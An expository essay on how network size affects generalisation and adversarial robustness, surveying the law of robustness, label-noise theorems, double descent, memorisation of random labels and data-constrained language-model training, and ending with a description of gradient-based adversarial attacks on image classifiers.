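The law is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost all at least 1 apart, so a function with a gentle bump of the right height around each training point can fit every label with a slope of order 1. Specifying the bumps' centres and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers, almost exactly the nd that the law requires. But this function doesn't generalise, even though it is large and smooth and fits the data. It gives 0 at almost every new input, because a new input is also far from every bump.

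### What the law leaves open

Digit images have 784 dimensions, one per pixel, but most pixels near the edge are always black and neighbouring pixels vary together. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest replacing d with an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. Published estimates of it are slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke warn that these may not be the right numbers for the law, because data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions.

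If MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a smooth fit needs roughly one to ten million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compared this with experiments by Madry and colleagues (2018), in which the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on altered digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The agreement is rough, and the tenfold range for the dimension makes it easy to achieve.

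For ImageNet, they assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands, and calculated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest networks trained for robustness on ImageNet in 2021 had between 100 million and a billion, so they raised the possibility that no robust ImageNet models existed simply because the networks were too small. But with the published dimension of 40, the same calculation gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks.

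The law also gives only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so size is necessary for a smooth fit to noisy labels but not sufficient. A network with 47 million parameters can fit the digits with a slope near 1, but the theorem also allows it a slope of 1,000. Whether training finds a smooth fit depends on the kind of network. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bombari and colleagues proved in 2023 that enough parameters suffice for very wide networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, where training barely moves the weights, but not for a simpler model with random features.

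The law has two further limits. It concerns only the steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. It also applies only to networks that fit the noise. A small network can be smooth if training stops before the error falls below σ², and by 2020 experiments had shown that stopping early helps with robust overfitting, a rise in robust test error late in adversarial training.

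### A law for classifiers

A classifier gives one of a few fixed answers, so its output jumps at the boundary between classes and has no finite Lipschitz constant. The scores behind the answers can have one, but it depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the answers. Von Berg and colleagues avoid both problems with a measure they call class stability, which is the distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer, averaged over the data distribution.

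Their theorem covers a finite set of classifiers, such as all the networks of one design with rounded weights, and p now stands for the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set. Suppose that even the best of them has a test error of at least R*, because of label noise or because the task is too hard for the design. If a classifier has a training error clearly below R*, its class stability is, with high probability, at most of order

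√(cp/(nd)) or √(c/d), whichever is larger

If c is 1, the first expression for MNIST is about 0.04 at 60,000 parameters and reaches 1 only at 47 million. A stability of order 1 therefore requires p to be of order nd, as in the original law.

When a single isoperimetric source produces both classes in similar numbers, this result is less informative than it seems. The signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a function of slope at most 1, so isoperimetry keeps it close to its average. That average must be near zero, because the distance is positive for many inputs and negative for many others. Most inputs therefore lie within about 1/√d of the boundary, whatever the number of parameters. The theorem is more informative if each class forms its own cloud of points, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to that case.

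Infinite sets of networks require a second measure because a tiny change in a weight can flip nearly every answer without moving the boundary. This happens in a network with one weight w and the score w · tanh(x) when w changes from 0.001 to −0.001, while the boundary stays at zero. The second measure is the average lead of the winning score divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores. This ratio does not depend on the scale of the scores and is never larger than the class stability. The parameter requirement is again of order nd.

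To test the theory, they trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, each between 128 and 2,048 units wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks (which scan an image with small patterns) on CIFAR-10. They kept only networks that reached 99% training accuracy. For each image, they searched for an alteration that changed the network's answer, gradually increasing the permitted size until they found one, and then averaged these sizes across images. Stability, measured this way, rose with width and then levelled off, and on CIFAR-10 it followed the same trend as test accuracy. The usual measures based on the size of the weights followed that trend much less closely. Stability also rose with width in MNIST networks whose units switch abruptly between two values, so the pattern does not depend on smooth scores.

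The experiments are consistent with the theory but do not test it closely. By a rough count, the eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 range from about 1.2 million parameters at width 256 to 36 million at width 2,048, while nd is 154 million if d is the number of pixel values. None of them comes near that threshold unless the effective dimension is much smaller, in which case some are far past it. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%. Class stability does not depend on whether an answer is right, so a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly stable, and on test images about half of the distances would be measured from a wrong answer.

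In another experiment, with artificial Gaussian data, when the data had a small variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off. At larger variances, stability rose and fell irregularly, and it declined in the widest networks. The theorem's upper limit cannot explain why these networks were less stable, because a larger variance means a larger c, which loosens the limit. Von Berg and colleagues conclude that the benefit of width depends on the data, and call for tests on more widths and harder datasets.

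### Data without isoperimetry

Real images may not be isoperimetric. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops that assumption and requires only that all inputs lie within a ball of radius 1. A smooth function can then vary much more from one input to another, and the exponent in the concentration formula loses its factor of d. The lower limit on the Lipschitz constant falls from √(nd/p) to √(n/p). With one parameter per training example, the limit is already of order 1.

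They infer that moderate overparameterisation, with p of order n, may be enough for a smooth fit. This is only a possibility. Their lower limit is weaker because it rests on a weaker assumption, and the stronger limit still holds for isoperimetric data. Their practical evidence is that a model with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. That is 20 parameters per image, so the original law would explain the result equally well if the effective dimension were about 20.

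They also proved a limit that holds for any number of parameters. Any function that fits the labels below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). This is because n points in a bounded d-dimensional space cannot all be far apart, and the function must change quickly between neighbours with different noise. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.01 in 784 dimensions, 2.1 in 15 dimensions and 245 in two.

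Low-dimensional data reduce the number of parameters that the original law requires, but under this second limit, having enough examples makes it impossible to fit the noise smoothly. Suppose 60,000 inputs lie along a line of length 1. Neighbours are then about 1/60,000 apart, so a wrongly labelled example next to a correct one forces a slope of order 60,000, however large the network. Wu and colleagues suggest using fewer training examples or adding input dimensions to spread them out, but not fitting the noise would also solve the problem, without discarding data.

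### Wrong labels as a cause of fragility

If most inputs lie close to a mislabelled training example, a network that fits every label will be easy to fool. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this. Suppose most inputs fall in a modest number of small balls of radius ρ, each containing a fair share of the data and only one true class, and label noise flips each training label with probability η. Given enough examples, every ball will contain at least one flipped example. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can move an input by 2ρ can move it onto the flipped example, where a network that fits every label gives the wrong answer.

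For example, suppose 100 equally probable balls contain all the data and 1% of the labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that every classifier that fits all the labels can be made to err on every input, whatever its design or number of parameters.

A classifier that fits mislabelled training points can still have zero test error. Suppose it is correct everywhere except exactly at those points. A new input almost never coincides with one of them, so ordinary testing finds no fault. Theorists call a fit to noise "benign overfitting" when the test error stays low. Under the narrower definition of overfitting, which requires test error to rise, this classifier does not overfit. Claim 2 attributes fragility to overfitting, but in this theorem the cause is interpolation of wrong labels.

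The pinpoint classifier also shows why a Lipschitz constant can be a misleading measure of robustness. Its output jumps at each mislabelled point, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A smooth function that fits the same labels has to spread each wrong answer over a wider region. This puts more inputs within an attacker's reach, so the smooth function can have a higher adversarial error.

Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. In their experiments, networks trained to fit noisy labels became more vulnerable as the noise increased. Adversarially trained networks did not fit some mislabelled images, but they also misclassified some unusual images that were correctly labelled, which helps to explain their lower accuracy on ordinary test images. Removing the wrong labels did not by itself make a network robust, and networks were much more vulnerable than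 memorised noise alone would make them.

They propose a second cause, which requires no noise: training tends to produce simple boundaries. In one of their examples, the data form small discs centred on points of a square grid, and the class alternates as on a chessboard. A straight line can separate the discs that occur in the data, and its test error approaches zero as the amount of data grows, but some inputs remain too close to it. A chessboard-shaped boundary leaves more room around every disc and can withstand slightly larger attacks with no errors. By a standard measure of statistical complexity (the VC dimension), this boundary is no more complex than the line, although it looks more complex. The theorem guarantees only that the line's adversarial error is at least 0.05%, so the example proves that a simple boundary can be less robust but doesn't show that the effect is large.

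The theorem about balls relies on a strong assumption, since nobody has shown that real images form a modest number of dense, single-class balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed it. Take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If the number of training examples is at least

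(8N/(μη)) · ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 against attacks of size ρ. The region is free to choose. A small, dense cluster needs few balls and hence few examples, but guarantees only a small adversarial error.

The number of balls grows exponentially with the dimension. The researchers themselves estimate that the theorem would need more than 10^784 training images to explain an effect already seen in experiments with 50,000 MNIST digits. They also tested whether the images having few effective dimensions could explain this gap. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial error reached 80% with 70% label noise and attacks of size 0.001, and also with 10% noise and attacks of size 0.004. In k dimensions, the theorem implies that making the attack four times larger should offset a 4^k-fold cut in noise. Here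 it offset a sevenfold cut, which would make k about 1.4. That is too low, because photographs certainly vary in more than two ways.

No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a data distribution on a high-dimensional sphere for which some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples, where d is the dimension, and still has an adversarial error close to zero. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion examples, though the result is exact only in the limit of large d. Although almost all points on the sphere belong to one of the two classes, the construction shows that fitting noise need not cause fragility when the examples are far apart.

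The vulnerability of real networks must therefore come partly from which of the possible fits training produces. Paleka and Sanyal attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of a design and training method to produce some functions rather than others. If a network cannot make an exception for a single point, fitting a mislabelled example also makes it give wrong answers nearby. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that randomly flipped labels do nearly as much harm as the worst flips an attacker could choose at a similar rate. In their experiments, however, human labellers' mistakes did less harm than the same number of random ones. Experiments with artificial label noise may therefore exaggerate the effect of the errors in ordinary datasets.

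Among later papers, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) examines how overfitting can harm robustness. But *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible error on both ordinary and altered inputs, as long as the alterations are moderate. The proof assumes the data come from a mixture of two thin-tailed distributions. Together with the example on the sphere, this result rules out the version of claim 2 in which fitting noise always makes a classifier fragile.

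### When extra parameters do harm

The label-noise theorems apply equally to small and large interpolating networks, so none of them shows that size itself causes fragility, although a network must be large enough to interpolate. Hassani and Javanmard (2022) studied the effect of size directly in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, using a model simple enough for an exact calculation.

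The model is a random-features network with one hidden layer of N units. The units' incoming weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the N outgoing weights. Each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is a linear function of the input plus noise. The network is trained adversarially, against alterations of length up to ε. The paper derives a formula for the network's adversarial risk, which is the expected squared error on altered test inputs. The formula is exact in the limit where N, d and the number of training examples n all grow in proportion. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched it closely.

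When ε is close to zero, the formula reproduces double descent, and the best network is infinitely large. When ε is larger, this changes:

- Without label noise and with ε up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at a finite size above N = n and rises beyond it.
- With ε = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 training examples per dimension, one of the settings they plotted has a risk that rises with N over the whole range.
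- With ε of 1 or more, the risk first rises with N, peaks somewhere above N = n and then falls, but it never gets as low as the risk of always answering 0.

The last of these results comes from a very strong attack. Moving the input by a distance of 1 can change the true linear function's output by 1, which is also the standard deviation of the part of the label that the function predicts. Without noise, its adversarial risk at ε = 1 is therefore 1, the same as for always answering 0. If the correct function does no better than a constant, the poor results of large networks at that attack strength are only weak evidence against size. The results for weak attacks are better evidence, because the true function's adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 is only 0.01.

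These results contradict any general claim that a larger network is more robust. They do not support the old view either, since the same large networks perform best on unaltered inputs. Random features are also a severe simplification. A fully trained network can adapt its first layer to the data, which may change how size affects its robustness.

### Which assumptions separate the results

The theorems do not contradict one another, because they cover different networks and measure different things.

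| Result | Does the network fit the noise? | Networks covered | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of robustness | Yes, at least in part | Every setting of p weights | Lower limit on the steepest slope |
| Law for classifiers | Yes, at least in part | Every classifier in a set | Upper limit on the average distance to the boundary |
| Label-noise theorems | Yes, completely | Every interpolating classifier of any size | Lower limit on adversarial error |
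| Random features | Only as far as adversarial training leads it to | The one function that training finds | Adversarial risk itself |

The law sets only a lower limit on the slope. As p grows, that limit falls and smoother fits become possible, but the network that training finds can still become more fragile. Hassani and Javanmard's formula describes that network, but only for one model and one kind of data. The law covers almost any design but does not predict how any particular network will behave.

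Another difference is that the law compares networks that all fit the noise in the training data, whereas adversarial training has less reason to fit a wrong label. It gives up some accuracy on the original examples to do better in the region around them. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a network with fewer parameters than examples may fit the training data imperfectly and have a small Lipschitz constant. The law permits such a network, which is compact and smooth, as the old view recommends.

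The results also assume attacks of different sizes. In the random-features model, an input has a length of about √d, so an attack of fixed length ε is only about ε/√d of the input's length. If we rescale the law to match, its lower limit of √(nd/p) becomes √(n/p), which is already of order 1 when the network has as many parameters as examples. The larger count of nd parameters is needed for the function to stay smooth over distances comparable to the length of the input. Hassani and Javanmard note that, for isoperimetric data of this kind, attacks much larger than 1/√d of the input's length defeat every model anyway.

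The label-noise theorems also depend on how dense the data is. If training examples are far apart compared with the size of an attack, a large enough network can fit wrong labels and leave most inputs safe. Extra parameters don't help when the examples are close together, because most inputs then have a mislabelled training example within the attack's reach.

Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between training error, smoothness and robust test error as "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, addressed part of it. Let ρ be the size of the attack and L the Lipschitz constant. An attack can change the output by at most Lρ, so the squared error on altered training inputs is at most (√(training error) + Lρ)². On altered test inputs the error is at least σ², because no function predicts the noise in new labels. Subtracting gives

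robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√(training error) + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, a training error of 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. So a network that fits noise smoothly will look much more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

However, limiting this gap does not limit the robust error, just as a small generalisation gap does not guarantee a low test error. The smooth network in the example could have a robust test error of little more than 0.25, the lowest value possible for any function, while a steep network with a smaller gap could have a much higher error. More and colleagues then derive lower limits on L. For the full set of smooth functions, the limit is of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues had found. For functions with a small robust loss, it also depends on the size of the attack. Neither limit includes the number of parameters, and More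 and colleagues note that it would enter only with a further assumption about the data, such as isoperimetry.

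## Experiments that vary network size and measure test error

The theorems don't settle claim 1, because they are consistent with a large network generalising either well or badly. If the claim is right and researchers train wider and wider networks on the same data, test error should fall until the networks are big enough to fit that data, and then rise.

### Widening a network past a perfect fit

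In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) varied the number of hidden units in networks with a single hidden layer and measured test error. They shrank the images to 100 pixels and trained on 50,000 from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10. They used no explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which discourages complicated fits by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or 3,520 weights, were enough for zero training error. Test error still kept falling as they added more units, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples.

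Wider networks might overfit and still have lower test error because they can represent the true pattern better. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a very small network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) on all the data and then changed every label that differed from its predictions. A network of that size could now represent the labels perfectly, so a wider one could not represent them any better. They then trained networks of different widths on 2,000 of these relabelled examples, and test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero. Even when they randomly changed 5% of the labels, they saw no significant overfitting.

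The researchers' explanation is that training favours some perfect fits over others. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the data, and they expected most of these settings to do very badly on new images. Training seems to find one that is simple in some respect other than size, perhaps one with small weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues worked out what this would mean for weight decay. Suppose a hidden unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and has incoming weights of total length a and an outgoing weight of size b. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves the unit's contribution to the network's output unchanged. The weight decay penalty for the unit is (a² + b²)/2, which such rescaling can reduce to ab, by making a and b equal. The lowest total penalty is therefore the sum of ab over all units, however many there are. They showed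 that, with n training examples, some best solution needs at most n + 1 units, even if infinitely many are available. With 2,000 examples, widening the network beyond 2,001 units cannot change the lowest possible value of training error plus penalty, though it may make that value easier to reach in training.

### Fitting random labels

Size might still limit a network in some less obvious way. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by training each of several image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

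| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

All four networks were trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images, and all reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The Inception network's generalisation gap was therefore about 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, even though the network and training settings were the same. So the number of parameters alone cannot determine the gap. The table also shows that the largest of the four had nearly the same test accuracy as the smallest, while the two of intermediate size did far better.

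Memorising random labels took only a small multiple of the usual training time. An Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million ImageNet images given random labels from 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with 3,072 inputs each, that comes to about 103,000 weights.

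*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the results with random labels make it hard to maintain that a large network effectively chooses from a small set of simple functions, whatever its architecture allows. If the set were small, the gap between training and test error would have to be small for any labels. Test error on random labels is unavoidably high, so training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero. This can be true only if the simplicity of the fit depends on the data, so that the same network finds a simple function when one fits the labels and a complicated one otherwise.

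Explicit regularisation did not account for the good results either. Weight decay and random cropping of the images raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but small compared with the difference in test accuracy between training on true labels and training on random ones.

### Double descent

The results so far contradict claim 1, but they do not explain why so many people had seen overfitting get worse with size. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, proposed one curve that covers both observations. As a network grows, test error first falls and then rises, as the bias-variance trade-off predicts. It peaks at about the size where the network can just fit the training data (the interpolation threshold), then falls a second time, which is why the pattern is called double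 descent.

Their clearest example used a random-features model trained on 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell below that of any small model, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

They found a similar curve when they trained every weight of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. It peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. They trained the network to match ten output numbers for each image, so it had 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 numbers to fit. Neyshabur and colleagues' network fitted 50,000 digits with far fewer weights, but it only had to give the right class the highest score. The threshold therefore depends on what counts as a fit, as well as on the size of the network and the data.

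Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the peak had gone unnoticed. It is narrow, so a researcher who tries only a few sizes can miss it and conclude that larger networks always have lower test error. Most practitioners also use regularisation or stop training when error on held-out data stops improving, and either practice flattens the peak.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for double descent in more modern networks. They varied the width of an 18-layer image classifier (ResNet18) up to its standard size, and did the same with a five-layer convolutional network and with transformers trained to translate. In their main ResNet experiments they trained for 4,000 passes through the data, much longer than usual. With 10% to 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, test error had a clear peak near the interpolation threshold. With the original labels,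 it only levelled off there. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and in translation, a peak appeared without added label noise.

Arora and colleagues later estimated the size of the effect in their 2023 study of pruning under label noise. They trained these networks with 20% of the labels scrambled and averaged the results over three runs.

| MNIST, fully connected: parameters | Test error | CIFAR-10, ResNet18: parameters | Test error |
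|---|---|---|---|
| 45,200 | 10.5% | 128,271 | 14.3% |
| 89,400 | 17.6% | 238,155 | 15.9% |
| 266,200 | 16.3% | 1,689,080 | 18.7% |
| 885,000 | 12.3% | 3,798,420 | 16.5% |
| 4,421,000 | 9.9% | 10,546,700 | 14.6% |
| 8,841,000 | 9.1% | 23,725,050 | 13.7% |

The first two or three sizes alone strongly support claim 1, but on MNIST the results from a few hundred thousand parameters upward support the opposite. The largest networks in the table have nearly 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet their test error is only 1.4 points lower on MNIST and 0.6 points lower on CIFAR-10. With this much label noise, most of the second descent only reverses the rise before it.

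### Why the error peaks

A linear model shows how this can happen. Each example has p independent Gaussian features with variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ², and the true weights have squared length r², the signal strength. The model learns p weights from n examples. If several sets of weights fit the data perfectly, training selects the set with the smallest squared length, as gradient descent does when it starts from zero.

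The expected squared error on a new example, beyond the noise in its own label, has a noise term and a bias term:

- For p below n − 1, the noise term is σ²p/(n − p − 1) and the bias is 0.
- For p above n + 1, the noise term is σ²n/(p − n − 1) and the bias is r²(1 − n/p).

With 100 examples, these are as follows.

| Parameters (p) | Noise term | Bias term |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02σ² | 0 |
| 95 | 23.75σ² | 0 |
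| 105 | 25σ² | 0.05r² |
| 1,000 | 0.11σ² | 0.90r² |

The reason is easiest to see with a single training example. A model with one feature x must set its weight to y/x, where y is the label. If x is close to zero, a little noise in y produces a very large weight. A model with 1,000 features can fit the same label by changing each weight slightly, and the squared length of the change due to noise averages only σ²/998. On a new example, these small changes mostly cancel. But the model has learned about only one direction out of 1,000, so it misses 99.9% of the signal, which is the bias term. With 100 examples, the same problem with noise occurs at p = 100, because only one set of weights fits and some combination of features has usually varied very little in the training data.

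Because of the bias term, a model with more parameters does not always have lower error. If r² = σ², the models with 50 and 1,000 parameters have almost the same error, 1.02σ² and 1.01σ². If r² = 5σ², the larger model's error is 4.61σ², more than four times the smaller model's.

However, the task changes from row to row. The 50-parameter model is fitted to a task with 50 relevant features, and the 1,000-parameter model to one with 1,000. *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) points out that much of the earlier work on linear regression also changes the problem as p grows. Imitating a width sweep requires keeping the task fixed and giving the model access to more and more of its features. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019), by Belkin, Hsu and Xu, analyses models of this kind.

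Suppose the task has 1,000 equally useful features, with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, and the model is given p of them. The other features act as additional noise, so the same formulas give the model's error. The last column below shows the error with the best strength of weight decay, calculated from a standard formula for large samples.

| Features seen (p) | Error, smallest perfect or best fit | Error, best weight decay |
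|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 50 | 10.6 | 4.98 |
| 95 | 136 | 4.96 |
| 105 | 141 | 4.96 |
| 500 | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

The largest model is now the best. Test error would peak even without label noise (σ² = 0), because the unseen features would still disturb the fit. This agrees with the view of Nakkiran and colleagues that label noise stands in for a more general mismatch between the task and what the model can represent. Such a mismatch may be why CIFAR-100 produces a peak without any wrong labels.

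*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) reports that with the right amount of weight decay, the peak in test error near the threshold disappears and each increase in network size lowers the error slightly. The peak is therefore partly a result of training the network to fit its data perfectly.

A larger model is not better in every version of this task. Belkin, Hsu and Xu contrast their result with models that add the most useful features first. If ten known features carried the whole signal, a model using only those ten would have an error of 0.11, while the model with all 1,000 would still have an error of 4.61. The old advice to keep models small is therefore sound when someone knows which features to leave out. The model with Gaussian features is also a teaching device. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026), which uses it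 to prove double descent, notes that such features often have little practical use.

### Training time and the amount of data

A network's ability to fit data also depends on how it is trained. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore replaced the number of parameters with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with an average training error close to zero. Longer training raises this number, while adding label noise or altered copies of the images lowers it. In their experiments, each change that made the data harder to fit moved the peak in test error towards larger networks.

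The peak also appeared when a fixed network was trained for longer, as it should if it depends on effective complexity. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a large ResNet18's test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data by the end of training showed the classical pattern, in which it is best to stop early. The smallest networks never reached the threshold and kept improving.

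More data can also push a network towards the threshold. In the linear model with 100 features and r² = 5σ², going from 50 examples to 95 raises the error from 3.5σ² to 24σ². Nakkiran and colleagues found a milder form of this in translation, where some transformers had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. Transformers larger or smaller than these benefited from the extra data.

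They also trained five ResNets on separately corrupted copies of the labels and combined their predictions by vote. Voting helped most near the peak. Averaging over networks reduces variance but not bias, so the excess error there seems to be mostly variance, which Geman and colleagues warned about in 1992. Their warning was correct for networks near the threshold, but people wrongly extended it to all larger networks.

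The general hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues is less precise than their experiments. It predicts that higher effective complexity lowers test error when that complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise it in a critical interval in between. They could not say how wide this interval is, and they chose the cut-off for "close to zero" training error by rule of thumb. One can therefore explain almost any rise in test error by saying that the network was in the critical interval.

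### What the extra units do

A wide network that generalises as well as a narrow one may be computing nearly the same function with more units than it needs. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) looked for two kinds of unneeded unit. A prunable unit can be removed without changing the network's outputs much. A redundant unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in its layer, so a narrower layer could compute the same function. A unit can be redundant without being prunable, for example if the network relies on two identical units with large outgoing weights of opposite sign.

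The researchers trained image classifiers at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their normal width, though they could widen only a single layer in the largest Inception networks. Accuracy did not fall as width increased in any of the networks. To count prunable units, they deleted units at random until 20% of the answers on test images had changed. To count redundant ones, they measured how many independent patterns of activity accounted for 95% of the variation in each layer.

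On ImageNet, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86 and the number of redundant units by 1.79 to 2.20. At a rate of 3.15, four doublings multiply the number of prunable units by about 98, while the total number of units grows 16-fold. On CIFAR-10, the two kinds grew at more similar rates, and the random starting weights affected which kind became more common. Dropout, weight decay and altered training images made a modest difference.

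This is evidence that large networks often behave like smaller ones, but it has limits. A network whose answers have changed on a fifth of the images computes only roughly the same function. A growth factor above 2 also doesn't mean that most of the added units are prunable. If 5 of 100 units are prunable, and doubling the width triples the number of prunable units, then 15 of 200 are prunable and 90 of the 100 added units are not. Casper and colleagues report that the number of units that are not prunable keeps rising with width.

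They also found spare units in networks trained on random labels, which generalise no better than chance. In these networks, the number of redundant units still more than doubled each time the width doubled. Spare units can help explain why widening a network does no harm, but not why the network generalises.

### What a width sweep leaves uncontrolled

A width sweep keeps the data and the general design fixed, so differences in test error must come from width or from one of several things that change with it, such as how long a network trains after it first fits the data perfectly. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNets of every width with the same learning rate and the same number of passes over the data. After 4,000 passes, a wide network may have fitted the data perfectly for most of its training, while a narrow one may have only just done so.

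Starting weights can also differ between networks of different sizes. In their experiments with fully trained networks, Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, because small networks otherwise got stuck at poor fits. They started the larger networks from random weights. When they used random starts throughout, the results were noisier but the double descent was still visible.

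The choice of when to stop training matters most for claim 1. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of their peaks in test error disappeared if they recorded each network's best test error during training instead of its final one, but a peak remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100. So if training stops at the right time, the range of sizes in which larger networks do worse is usually narrow or absent.

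A learning rate or weight decay that works well for a small network may work badly for a large one. If an experiment uses the same settings at every size, differences in test error caused by tuning will look like effects of size. Tuning each size separately avoids this, but the experiment then measures the combined effect of size and tuning.

### Language models that run short of text

Language models have usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it. Repetition is becoming more common because computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied repetition using up to 900 billion training tokens and models with up to 9 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of computing, up to four passes through the same text were almost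 as good as new text. With more passes, the value of additional computing eventually fell to zero. In their formula for predicting loss, parameters beyond the number that the distinct text can support also have diminishing value.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train a model when text is limited but computing power is not. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of only 10 million parameters, and their models were many times larger. With the usual settings, adding parameters and passes over the data eventually increased the loss on held-out text. This is the kind of overfitting that claim 1 describes, and it occurred in a current type of model without artificial label noise.

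They then tuned the regularisation and found that the best weight decay was about 30 times the standard value. With that change, held-out loss fell steadily as the models grew, following a power law in the number of parameters. The usual settings come from training on plentiful text, where models need less regularisation. Over the sizes they tested, the results with tuned weight decay contradict claim 1, although a sweep at the usual settings would have supported it.

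Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, taking it below what a single model of any size seemed able to reach. They then trained one model, an eighth of the size of the combined set, to imitate the set, and it kept 83% of the improvement. The smaller model had enough parameters to generalise better than it would have after ordinary training on the same text, but they needed the larger set to train it to do so.

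## Experiments that vary network size and measure fragility in image classifiers

An image classifier can generalise well and still be fragile. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to classify MNIST digits, and it got 99.2% of test images right. They then changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), in the direction that raised the network's error, and its accuracy fell to 6.4%.

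That refutes claim 4 for a real network, but it doesn't explain the fragility. The old view is that surplus weights cause fragility by making the network overfit. If so, narrower versions of the same network should withstand attacks better, and a network of fixed size should become easier to fool as it overfits. These two predictions need separate experiments, and the results differ.

### How researchers attack a network

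Nobody can try every permitted alteration of an image. Attacks use the gradient instead, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the network's loss. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Every pixel value changes by the full limit ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. For small colour photographs, the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps of brightness.

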